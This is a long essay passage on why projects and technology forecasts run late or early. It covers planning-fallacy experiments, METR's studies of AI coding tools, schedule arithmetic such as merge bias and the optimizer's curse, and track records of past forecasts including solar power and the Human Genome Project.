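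The gap between a demonstration and a product is far more general, and will appear wherever people rely on a product many thousands of times and can't easily catch or repair its mistakes. A short demonstration of such a product is weak evidence of how much work remains, even when nobody staged it to impress. Permits and public resistance can also delay any technology that puts bystanders at risk. People have disabled Waymo's cars by putting traffic cones on them, and Karpathy expects other kinds of AI to meet similar resistance.

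## Experiments on how people estimate their own completion times

Safety, permits and the cost of a fleet delayed self-driving cars, but people also finish later than they predicted on work that involves none of these. Psychologists have studied this with tasks as ordinary as writing a term paper, where they can record when people expect to finish, when they do, and sometimes what they think in between.

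### Students' predictions

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, ran five studies with university students. In one, they telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would submit it. They also asked for the dates if everything went as well as possible and as badly as possible.

The average best guess was 33.9 days. The students who finished took 55.5 days on average, and four others still hadn't submitted two terms later. Only 30 percent finished by their best guess. Fewer than half finished within their worst-case time, which should have been long enough for nearly all of them. Still, students who guessed later dates tended to finish later (a correlation of 0.77).

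Other students predicted when they would finish smaller jobs, including school work and chores such as fixing a bicycle. The lateness ratios below come from the averages and leave out jobs still unfinished when the researchers last checked, so they are probably a little low.

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Lateness ratio | Finished by predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis, best guess | 33.9 | 55.5 | 1.6 | 30% |
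| Honours thesis, worst case | 48.6 | 55.5 | 1.1 | 49% |
| School work planned for the next week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 1.8 | 37% |
| Chores planned for the next week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 43% |
| School project planned for the next two weeks | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 44% |
| One-hour computer tutorial | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 29% |

Among the students whose school work for the next week had an outside deadline, 81 percent met the deadline but only 39 percent met their own prediction. On average they had 12.9 days, expected to need 5.9 and took 11.0. The ratio of time taken to time allowed was about 0.85, and the ratio of time taken to time predicted was about 1.9.

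### What people think about while predicting

Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students, each alone with a tape recorder, to say every thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71 percent of a student's thoughts were plans for doing the work, 3 percent were about what might go wrong, and 7 percent were about past projects, mostly ones that had gone as expected.

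When asked, most of these students could remember missing a completion date. But they tended to attribute their own lateness to something temporary and specific to that project, more than they did a friend's lateness. That would make the past seem irrelevant to the next prediction. Buehler and colleagues admit that the students may also have picked episodes that really were exceptional.

The next experiment tested whether people predict better when they have to consider their past experience. The researchers gave 123 students one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and the computer recorded when they finished. Some students just predicted a date. Others first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such assignments, but this made almost no difference. On average, they predicted they would finish in 5.3 days and took 6.3.

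The remaining students had to work out when they would finish the tutorial if they behaved as usual, then use their past experience to describe a plausible way this could happen. Their predicted and actual completion times both averaged 7.0 days, and 60 percent finished on time, twice the share among students who had simply predicted a date.

This is good evidence that the outside view can remove optimism, but it did not make individual predictions more accurate. Students who connected past and present were still wrong by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 for those given no prompting. More of them guessed too late, and their errors cancelled out those of the students who still guessed too early. Adjusting a set of technology forecasts for past delays could likewise correct the average without showing which forecasts were wrong. Describing a slower future might also have removed the optimism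 without any reference to the past, and the experiment had no group that could rule this out.

### Observers and participants

People seem to be less optimistic about other people's work. Buehler and colleagues had 123 new students predict when another student would finish the tutorial. Each saw the deadline and the other student's own prediction. Some also read that student's plans, some read about the student's record with past assignments, and some read both.

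The observers predicted 8.5 days on average, three days more than the students had predicted. This was too pessimistic, since the students took 6.8 days. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the student's past when explaining their prediction, compared with 2 percent of the students, and observers were about four times as likely to mention possible problems. Knowing the student's record can't fully explain the longer predictions, because observers who saw only the plans still predicted 8.0 days.

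The planning fallacy is therefore a weak reason to move a forecast later when it comes from outside the project. A company's launch date comes from the people doing the work, but someone forecasting a rival's product is more like the observers in these experiments, and might just as easily predict a date that is too late as one that is too early. AI researchers predicting the progress of their whole field are somewhere in between, since each does only a small part of the work.

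Although observers in this experiment erred on the late side, Buehler and colleagues expect observers to predict too early when a task takes longer than the person's past tasks did. The observers also knew the deadline, and forecasters have no such date for an invention.

### Other explanations for optimistic dates

People might base their estimates on past tasks and still be wrong because they misremember how long those tasks took. Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie argued in 2005 that we underestimate how long a task will take because we underestimate how long it took before. If so, the bias should disappear for a task we have never done. Roy and Christenfeld (2007), in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration*, found in two experiments that it did. They also found that experience with a task and the delay before estimating affected memories and predictions in the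 same way.

People seem to predict task durations more accurately when they are told how long tasks actually took. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008), in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, gave people this information in three experiments, and predictions improved each time. In one experiment, they told people at places such as fast food restaurants and video arcades how long a task had taken others on average.

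Bad memory doesn't explain the tutorial experiment, though. The students remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline, but they finished the tutorial roughly three to five days before it. Relying on that memory would have made their predictions too late, but their predictions were too early, so they must have largely set the memory aside.

The result for unfamiliar tasks makes it harder to apply the planning fallacy to inventions. If people are optimistic because they misremember similar work, it is unclear why they would be optimistic about something nobody has done before. They might still be optimistic for other reasons, but the memory experiments don't provide one.

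Another possibility is that people overlook parts of the task. In a 2004 experiment by Kruger and Evans, people expected their Christmas shopping to take longer if they first listed everyone they planned to buy gifts for. Kruger also studied getting ready for a date, formatting a document and preparing a meal. According to a magazine article quoted in NYU Stern's *Prof. Justin Kruger's research on punctuality is cited*, breaking tasks into steps made people's guesses much more accurate.

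Later experiments make this look less dependable. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, asked 152 students how long they would need to format a document to match a printed page. Students gave lower estimates when the question mentioned adding italics and boldface, which is quick, than when it mentioned no particular step. In another experiment, students gave longer estimates for getting ready for a date when the question mentioned an early step, taking off their jogging clothes, than when it mentioned a late one, putting on their chosen outfit. Mentioning steps that people would have thought of anyway had no effect. The students only imagined doing these tasks, so the experiments can't show which estimates were closest.

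The wording of a request also affects professionals' estimates. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik asked software professionals about the same work in two ways. Those asked how much they could complete in a given number of hours gave much lower estimates of the effort required than those asked how many hours the work would take. A manager who asks what the team can finish by December may therefore get a more optimistic answer than one who asks how long the product will take.

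People may also promise an early date to make a good impression. To test this, Buehler and colleagues told some of the students with a week's work ahead that the study was meant to check the accuracy of their predictions. These students were just as optimistic as the others. The students also seem to have believed their own dates. On average they were 74 percent sure of finishing their school work on time, but only 37 percent did.

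That is fairly strong evidence that optimism doesn't require a motive to deceive. It provides little evidence about companies that may underestimate on purpose to win a contract. A late result also doesn't prove that anyone was optimistic by temperament. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) lists selection bias and deception among the other possible causes, and a schedule can run late even when the estimate for each task is unbiased.

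### How far the results extend

Underestimation is less consistent across the wider literature than these experiments suggest. In *From Origami to Software Development*, a review of research on time predictions, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2012) found that engineering and management studies reported underestimates more often than overestimates, but psychology studies did not.

Task length may explain some of the variation. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, used tasks lasting 1 to 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate the duration of tasks under two minutes and underestimate the duration of long ones.

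Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen warn that random error can produce part of this pattern. Suppose a developer predicts ten hours for each of 20 similar jobs, and the jobs average ten hours but vary randomly between five and fifteen. If we sort the jobs by how long they took, we will find that the developer overestimated the short ones and underestimated the long ones, even though the predictions had no bias. Lists of famously late games have a similar problem, because the games were chosen for being late.

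Their review also notes that many studies don't distinguish hours of work from delivery dates. The tutorial took about an hour, so students who finished days later than they had predicted had probably just started later than they meant to. Misjudging the difficulty of a problem is a different mistake, and seems more likely in a ten-year research programme. None of these experiments asked people to predict when they would finish a task that might turn out to be impossible. Students know that an essay can be finished because other students have finished theirs.

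### METR's trial of AI coding tools

In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested experienced software developers on their own projects. Fortune reports that 16 developers did 246 tasks, half with AI tools and half without. METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24 percent on average, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

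METR's confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 percent, so its size was quite uncertain. Outside experts also overestimated how much the tools would help, so the error doesn't look like the planning fallacy.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the result was unreliable because more developers refused to take part if they would have to work without AI. METR (2026) estimated that ten developers from the original trial now took 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and that 47 new developers took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

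METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made working without AI even less attractive.

The slowdown itself is almost certainly out of date. The rapid rewrites of Bun and GitHub's Copilot software in 2026 would be very hard to explain if AI still slowed experienced engineers down. METR's November pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), also found that people using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Everyone in the pilot had AI, so it can't show how much time either model saves compared with working without AI.

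People may still be bad at judging how much they gain from AI. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed their work. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven people reported at least tenfold gains on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

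METR (2026) also tried to avoid self-reports. An AI model read 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with a coding agent and estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings for the seven staff members ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. Those figures cover only tasks on which they used the agent, so they overstate the savings across all their work.

METR's 2025 trial tested estimates of how much a tool speeds up someone's work, not forecasts of AI progress. A developer who overrated the tools of early 2025 could still have predicted the tools of 2026 correctly, or expected them too late. The trial matters for AI timelines mainly when a forecaster estimates the pace of AI research from developers' own reports of their speed-up.

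## How delay follows from the arithmetic of schedules

A project can finish late even if nobody was optimistic about any part of it. Even if the errors in the separate estimates balance out, the planned finish date can still be too early because of how the tasks fit together or how someone chose the date.

### Steps that must all succeed

Suppose the payroll project has ten independent steps, and the team gives each one a date it has an 80 percent chance of meeting. The chance that all ten meet their dates is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent.

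The whole project may still have a much better chance than that. If one step finishes a week early and the next can start at once, the spare week can absorb a later delay. When saved time always carries over like this, and the errors are similar in size and follow a bell curve, a plan with ten 80 percent dates has a better than 99 percent chance of meeting its final date. The 11 percent figure applies when a late step delays the project but an early one doesn't help, for instance because each step needs a specialist who is free only in a certain week. It also applies to a forecast that comes true only if ten separate things all happen by a given year.

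### Parallel tracks

When tasks run side by side, an early finish on one can't make up for a late finish on another, because the project has to wait for the slowest. If five teams each have an even chance of finishing their part of the payroll system by August, the chance that all five do is (½)⁵, or about 3 percent. If each part takes 12 months on average, with a standard deviation of 3 months, the slowest takes about 15.5 months on average. The lateness ratio is then 1.3, even though every team's estimate was unbiased.

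The US Government Accountability Office calls this effect merge bias. In GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, two tests that each have a 60 percent chance of finishing on time have only a 36 percent chance of both doing so, and a third such test lowers that to 22 percent. GAO also describes a Coast Guard ship programme whose last review had listed one risk, although the ship's 2011 schedule had 57 paths leading to a single delivery milestone. If the paths were independent, each would have needed almost a 99 percent chance of being on time for the milestone to have a 50 percent chance.

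Some standard planning methods don't account for this. PERT, a technique for estimating a project's length from uncertain task times, uses only the path, or chain of tasks, expected to take longest and leaves out the chance that another path will take longer. In an example from PMI's *Project schedule risk analysis*, three merging paths take 24 days on average, but the PERT estimate is 21. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a project whose manager would have thought the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor. The error is largest when the paths have similar lengths and very uncertain durations. Planners can avoid it by simulating the whole schedule many times with random task times.

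### Correlation between tasks

These calculations assume independence, but tasks in the same project often share a supplier, a budget or a manager. Suppose the five payroll teams all rely on one supplier. Half the time the supplier does well and each team has an 80 percent chance of meeting the date, and otherwise each has a 20 percent chance. Every team still has an even chance overall, but the chance that all five finish on time is now

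½ × 0.8⁵ + ½ × 0.2⁵ = 16 percent

That is about five times the figure for independent teams. Multiplying probabilities as though tasks were independent can therefore make a plan look much less likely to succeed than it is.

When tasks are done one after another, correlation doesn't change their average total time, but it makes very long delays more likely because early tasks no longer tend to offset late ones. If ten tasks each have a standard deviation of one month, the total has a standard deviation of about 3 months when the tasks are independent and 10 months when they all run late or early by the same amount.

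### Skewed task times

A four-week task can finish at most four weeks early, but it can finish a year late. One common way to model this is the lognormal distribution, in which a task is as likely to take more than twice its median time as less than half. With a median of m and a spread of σ,

most likely time = m × e^(−σ²)

mean time = m × e^(σ²/2)

Suppose the payroll team has ten independent tasks to do one after another, each with a median of 4 weeks and a σ of 0.5.

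| Estimate used | One task | Ten tasks added up | Chance of finishing all ten by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely time | 3.1 weeks | 31 weeks | under 2% |
| Median | 4.0 weeks | 40 weeks | about 25% |
| Mean | 4.5 weeks | 45 weeks | just over 50% |

A planner who adds up the most likely time for each task will promise 31 weeks for work that takes 45 weeks on average, a lateness ratio of about 1.45. Only mean times can safely be added up, because their sum is the mean time for the whole project.

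The most uncertain task often adds the most to a project's average duration. *Why software projects take longer than you think* (Bernhardsson, 2019) gives an example of three tasks, each with a median of one week but with σ at 0.5, 1 and 2. Together they take 10.2 weeks on average, and the most uncertain one accounts for 7.4 of those weeks. Bernhardsson also analysed a set of software estimates in which the ratio of actual to estimated time had a median of exactly 1 and a mean of 1.81. He warns that this was just one dataset he found online.

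Adding up most likely costs doesn't seem to explain why IT projects go over budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say the budgets in their 2022 paper were typically presented as "most likely" cases. But *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 1,870 of the 4,677 projects, or 40 percent, went over budget. If the budgets had really been sums of most likely costs, well over half of the projects should have overrun.

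### Choosing the earliest date

Suppose three firms bid to build the payroll system. Each would take 24 months, and each gives an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 6 months. If the client chooses the firm with the earliest date, that firm's estimate will on average be about 19 months, which is 0.85 standard deviations too low. The project will have a lateness ratio of about 1.3, even though the firms' estimates were right on average.

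Smith and Winkler (2006) argue in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the option with the best estimate should expect to be disappointed, because its high rank is partly a sign of an error in its favor. The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ. In a correction to their figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the average disappointment at 0.85 standard deviations for three equal options, 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. It grows with the number of options and reaches about two standard deviations with 30 equal ones, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate toward what one would have expected beforehand, which is similar to Kahneman and Tversky's corrected estimate.

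The same thing happens when a newspaper quotes only the earliest forecast. If ten people give unbiased dates for an invention, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of two years, the earliest date will be about three years too early on average. Quoting the median avoids this, though it can't remove an error that all ten share.

Selection also weakens Flyvbjerg's argument that if honest mistakes caused cost overruns on railways, the errors would scatter around zero. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, show that this doesn't follow, because we see final costs only for projects that somebody chose to build. They took 461 proposed Swedish road and rail investments, treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, and added random errors to create estimates. They then picked the 100 projects with the highest estimated ratio of benefits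 to costs. The chosen projects cost about 15 percent more than estimated when the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, and about 30 percent more when it was 50 percent. The overruns also grew when the selection was stricter.

Their simulation shows that selection could produce overruns as large as those in many studies of transport projects, but they acknowledge that it doesn't rule out lying.

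The winner's curse among software bidders, described earlier, is another case of this. Jørgensen, in *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers*, gives a formula for the expected shortfall, as a share of the average estimate:

shortfall = (1 − r × s) × (1 − w)

Here r is the correlation between estimated and actual effort, s is the spread of actual effort divided by the spread of estimates, and w is the chosen estimate divided by the average one. In his example r is 0.6, s is 0.5 and w is 0.5, which gives 35 percent. If the average estimate were 1,000 hours, a client who chose a firm that estimated 500 hours should expect it to need 850. Another paper, *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects* (Jørgensen, 2013), found that few software providers were aware of the effect.

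### How long a late project still has to run

When a project misses its date, people often assume it must be nearly finished. Whether that is reasonable depends on the distribution of completion times. Under the power law used earlier for overruns, also called a Pareto distribution, the chance that a project still unfinished at time t will last until at least x is (t/x)^α. Adding up this chance over all later times gives the expected remaining time:

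∫ from t to ∞ of (t/x)^α dx = t / (α − 1), for α above 1

So the longer the project has already taken, the longer its expected remaining time is. If α is 1 or less, the expected remaining time is infinite.

The schedule data in the 2022 paper gave an α of 2.3. If the payroll project, planned for 24 months, is still going after 36, its expected remaining time is 36/1.3, or about 28 months. If it is still going after 48, that rises to about 37 months. Very long delays pull these averages up, so the medians are lower, at about 13 and 17 months.

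If a project's duration follows an exponential distribution, the project has the same chance of finishing every month, however long it has been running, so its expected remaining time never changes. With a 5 percent chance each month, the expected remaining time is always 20 months. Under a bell curve, it shrinks as the project goes on.

The exponential model suits a wait for a chance event that is no likelier next month than it was last month, such as success in a random search. The Pareto model suits projects whose difficulty nobody knows at the start, because a delay is then evidence that the work is hard. Even if each project's monthly chance of finishing stays constant, the easy ones finish first, and those still open after several years are mostly hard. To choose between the models, we can plot the share of projects still unfinished against time. A straight line means an exponential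 distribution if only the vertical axis is logarithmic, and a power law if both axes are. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) uses this method to study how long species survive.

Neither model should override direct evidence of progress. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed predicting how long something will last from its present age alone, using a rule equivalent to an α of 1. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* points out that the rule gave Gott, then 46, a one in three chance of living past 139. We already know roughly how long people live, just as a team with two small, familiar tasks left knows roughly how long those tasks will take.

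### Unfinished and cancelled projects

A record of only finished projects can mislead. Suppose ten projects each had a 12-month plan. Five finished, after 10, 12, 14, 18 and 20 months. The other five are still going, after 13, 16, 22, 24 and 30 months. Among the finished projects, 40 percent were on time and the median duration was 14 months. But only two of all ten projects, or 20 percent, met their plans.

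Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, uses the unfinished projects too. Each time a project finishes, we work out what share of those still being followed at that point carried on, and multiply these shares together:

9/10 × 8/9 × 6/7 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.41

The project that has run for 13 months counts in the first two fractions but not in the later ones, because we don't know what happens to it after month 13. The running product first falls below one half at 20 months, so the estimated median is 20 months instead of 14, and the lateness ratio is 1.67 instead of 1.17.

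This method assumes that the projects that drop out of the data would have gone on like the rest. That is reasonable for a project that started recently, but a cancelled one was probably in trouble. To estimate the chance of having a working system by a certain date, it is better to count cancelled projects as never finishing, as in the earlier payroll example.

Leaving out unresolved cases can also make forecasters look too pessimistic. Suppose a group forecast in 2023 that some events would happen around 2030. By 2026, only the events that came early have happened, so scoring only those would make the group seem to always predict too late.

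### Adding people to a late project

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". The people who already know the work have to train the new ones, the team has to divide the tasks again, and a larger team needs more coordination. A team of three has 3 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, and a team of nine has 36.

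Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law* includes part of an example from Brooks. Three people have four months for a job of 12 person-months, but the first month's work takes two months. If the rest of the estimate is right, 9 person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, while the other two do 2 person-months of work. That leaves five people one month to do 7 person-months of work, plus whatever work the reorganisation added.

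The team will miss its deadline, but it may still finish sooner than it would have without the new people. Without them, the original three would have needed three more months and finished a month late. The five could finish the remaining 7 person-months of work in 1.4 months, about two weeks late. Hiring makes the project later only if reorganising, testing and coordinating add more than 3 person-months of work.

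Brooks called his law an oversimplification. According to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*, the simulation study *Brooks' Law Revisited* (1999) found that adding people always raised a project's cost but delayed it only under certain constraints on the order of the work. QSM, a company that sells estimation software, found in its own data that projects with large teams did not take notably longer than average, but they cost more and had lower quality. Managers who add staff may have been facing harder deadlines already, so this comparison doesn't establish the effect of hiring. *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (McConnell, 1999) cites a British study in which about half of the managers of badly overrunning projects had tried adding staff.

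### When the arithmetic favours early arrival

When there are several ways to reach a goal and only one has to work, parallel tracks make the goal likely to be reached sooner rather than later. If five independent routes each have an even chance of succeeding by a certain date, the chance that at least one does is 97 percent. With ten routes that each have only a 20 percent chance, it is still 89 percent. If each of five routes takes 12 months on average, with a standard deviation of 3 months, the fastest takes about 8.5 months on average. A forecast of 12 months based on careful study of one route would therefore be about 3.5 months too late for the goal, even if it were right about that route.

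Correlation weakens this effect too. If the five routes share the supplier described earlier, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 97 to 84 percent. Each route may also need several parts to work. If three companies each need five independent parts, and each part has an even chance of being ready by the date, the chance that at least one company succeeds is only 9 percent. It would take 22 such companies to reach even odds.

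A process that speeds itself up can also finish earlier than an unbiased estimate of its current pace implies. Suppose a job would take 24 months at today's speed, but the speed rises in proportion to the work done and has doubled by the end. The job then takes 24 × ln 2, or about 17 months, a lateness ratio of 0.7. AI systems that help with AI research might speed up AI progress in this way. But a forecaster who has already allowed for a speed-up will predict too early a date if the speed-up is smaller than expected.

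## Do technology forecasts in general run late?

Bottlenecks tend to make projects late, but competing routes to an invention can make it arrive early, so we can't work out from arithmetic alone whether technologies typically arrive earlier or later than forecast. Several researchers have checked old forecasts against the outcomes. Broadly, they found that many of the predicted events never happened, and those that did came early about as often as late.

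### Forecasts for 2000 and 2020

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds rate how well each forecast had turned out on a five-point scale. About 45 percent earned an average rating in the top two grades. The highest-rated forecasts included business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and the lowest-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

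Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points out that they said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts. They also listed "less likely" innovations, and would still have bet on some of these at five to one. If so, they must have given each item on the main list a chance above the 83 percent those odds imply.

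About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright suggests that steady gains in computing were already visible in 1967, which made its future easier to predict. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, similarly argues that someone in 1966 who projected past progress forward would have expected far more than happened in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics.

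Albright's scoring can detect innovations that came later than forecast, but not ones that came earlier. The whole list had the same deadline, so an innovation that came decades before Kahn and Wiener expected would count as a success. The scoring also leaves out inventions they didn't think of.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a much better record. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a war novel, and had ten senior US Army scientists score them from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65.

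The scientists gave full marks if any country had a fully tested system, if anyone was selling one, or if a military was using one even experimentally. These criteria measure capability, and some of the technologies might have failed a test of deployment. A technology that arrived in 2005 also scored the same as one that arrived in 2020. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they didn't count technologies that nobody had predicted.

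Looser collections of predictions are harder to interpret. For *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky had a research firm score predictions that three science fiction writers had made in their nonfiction, mostly about events at least 30 years ahead. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke got about half right, and Robert Heinlein got about 35 percent right. Karnofsky admits that there is no clear standard for judging how good those results are.

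People who score their own predictions have a conflict of interest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed 86 percent accuracy for his. According to an article quoted in Luu's *Futurist predictions*, that figure counts 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as off by only a year or two. Luu disputes the figure. Karnofsky looked at outside assessments and thinks Kurzweil's predictions were too aggressive overall but included some notable hits.

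### Whether it happened and when

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, studied the timing of about 300 forecasts. They counted a forecast as successful if the actual wait was within 30 percent of the predicted wait, a lateness ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. Of forecasts up to ten years ahead, 38 or 39 percent succeeded, compared with only 14 percent of longer ones. Forecasters overestimated the wait as often as they underestimated it. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

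Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later ran a larger study of long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) applied the same 30 percent rule to 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Only 128 were about technology, and most of the rest were about population, the economy, energy and the environment. The table gives her results for the five main methods, excluding 12 forecasts that missed by more than 23 years.

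| Method | Forecasts | Happened at all | Happened within 30% of the predicted wait | Average timing of those that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 78 | 67% | 49% | 0.6 years late |
| Extending trends by judgment | 36 | 69% | 42% | 0.4 years early |
| Models | 107 | 59% | 38% | 1.4 years early |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 50% | 31% | 0.8 years early |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 33% | 17% | 6.3 years early |

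Mullins concludes that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. That holds for the events that had happened, which on average happened about a year earlier than predicted. But the other 44 percent had not happened, so leaving them out of the timing errors is like judging a set of projects only by those that finished.

The 12 omitted forecasts all seem to have been late, since Mullins says they gave the trend line a slight upward slope. If each was at least 23 years late, including them would move the average from a year early to roughly on time, or a little late.

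The result for experts is the clearest example of the problem. The early arrivals that make their forecasts look successful come from a single 1964 RAND study, and two-thirds of the events in the table's sample hadn't happened at all. Some of the early arrivals may not be real. The study forecast that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. In such cases, Mullins's team assumed that they had probably misunderstood the forecast.

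Only some forecast events that never happened should count as delays. A forecast that an economy will grow by 3.5 percent a year can be wrong without the growth being "late". But a machine that was forecast for 1990 and never arrived should count, because it is like an abandoned project.

We also can't say how biased these forecasters were without knowing what odds they had in mind, since dates given at even odds should be missed about half the time. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study, found it hard to learn much from such collections because forecasters rarely said how confident they were and often used vague wording. It's also unclear how difficult the predictions were. Mullins reports that every method beat random guessing, which she put at a 21 percent success rate, but expert opinion scored only 17 percent, and her test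 showed only that this wasn't significantly worse than guessing.

### Solar power

Unlike most forecasts of software projects, forecasts of solar power have been too pessimistic. In 2022 Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford described 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 percent a year, and none was as high as 6 percent. Costs actually fell by about 15 percent a year. Over a decade, the average projection amounts to a fall of 23 percent, compared with 80 percent at the actual rate.

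Forecasts of solar installation also predicted growth that was too slow. In 2010 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected that the world would have about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2024. The world reached that level around January 2015, which gives a lateness ratio of about 0.3. The agency's projections depend on assumptions about government policy, so subsidies it hadn't assumed may explain part of the error. But it made similar errors year after year, often expecting annual installations to level off when they kept growing.

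Simple trend models did better. Meng and colleagues (2021) compared expert forecasts of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with forecasts from two rules. One, often called Moore's law, assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. The other, Wright's law, assumes that it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

cost = first cost × (total production)^(−b)

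Each doubling of production lowers cost by a fraction of 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, cost falls 20 percent per doubling, which is roughly the long-run rate for solar panels. If production grows at a steady percentage rate, it doubles at regular intervals, and the two rules give the same curve.

The models' median forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges included the actual costs more often. But both the models and the experts underestimated progress in almost every technology. Solar capacity grew about eighteenfold between 2010 and 2020, which is a little over four doublings. If costs had fallen 20 percent with each doubling, they would have dropped by about 60 percent, but they actually dropped by 80 percent.

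### The Human Genome Project

Large projects sometimes finish early too. The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 with a plan to sequence human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. In April 2003, its leaders announced that they had finished under budget after 12.5 years, which gives a lateness ratio of 0.83.

As with the payroll system, the ratio depends on what counts as finished. The 2003 sequence covered about 99 percent of the regions that contain most genes, but about 8 percent of the whole genome was missing. In 2022, researchers published a version that filled nearly all of those gaps. If the project is counted as finished then, the ratio is 2.1. But the 2003 version did most of what biologists wanted, so the lower ratio seems fairer.

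The project may also have benefited from competition. In 1998 a private company, Celera, set out to sequence the genome first, and the public project's leaders brought their own target forward. Most of the work was repeating the same operation on different pieces of DNA, and progress on one piece didn't usually have to wait for another. The machines also kept getting faster and cheaper.

### Projects and trends

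This suggests that delivering a specified product differs from following a trend. One missing essential part can delay a whole product, such as a payroll system. A trend tracks a quantity that many groups improve separately, such as the cost of solar power per watt. If one factory's new process fails, another's may still bring the average cost down.

A trend also has a recorded past, so extending it is a way of taking the outside view. Someone planning an unusual product has to find comparable projects before they can do the same. The rate of improvement can turn out faster or slower than before, so there is no obvious reason for trend forecasts to run late.

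The distinction is useful, but there are exceptions on both sides. In May 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and Apollo 11 did it in July 1969, a lateness ratio of about 0.95. Apollo was a specified product with many parts that had to work together, and much of the technology didn't exist in 1961. But NASA had an enormous budget and an immovable deadline, and few projects have either.

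Trends can also stop. The clock speed of computer processors rose rapidly through the 1990s, and Intel expected the design behind its Pentium 4 chip to reach 10 gigahertz. The chip never got past 3.8, because faster versions produced too much heat. Two decades later, the fastest desktop processors run at only about 6 gigahertz. In 2000, clock speed and the number of transistors on a chip both seemed to be growing steadily. Extending the transistor trend would have worked well, but forecasts based on clock speed would have been far too early.

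Mullins's results point to the same problem. In a NASA report, forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded 68 percent of the time, but forecasts made by the same general method in a UN report on agriculture succeeded only 2 times in 10. A measured trend helps, but the forecaster also needs some reason to think it will continue.

### AI predictions before 2015

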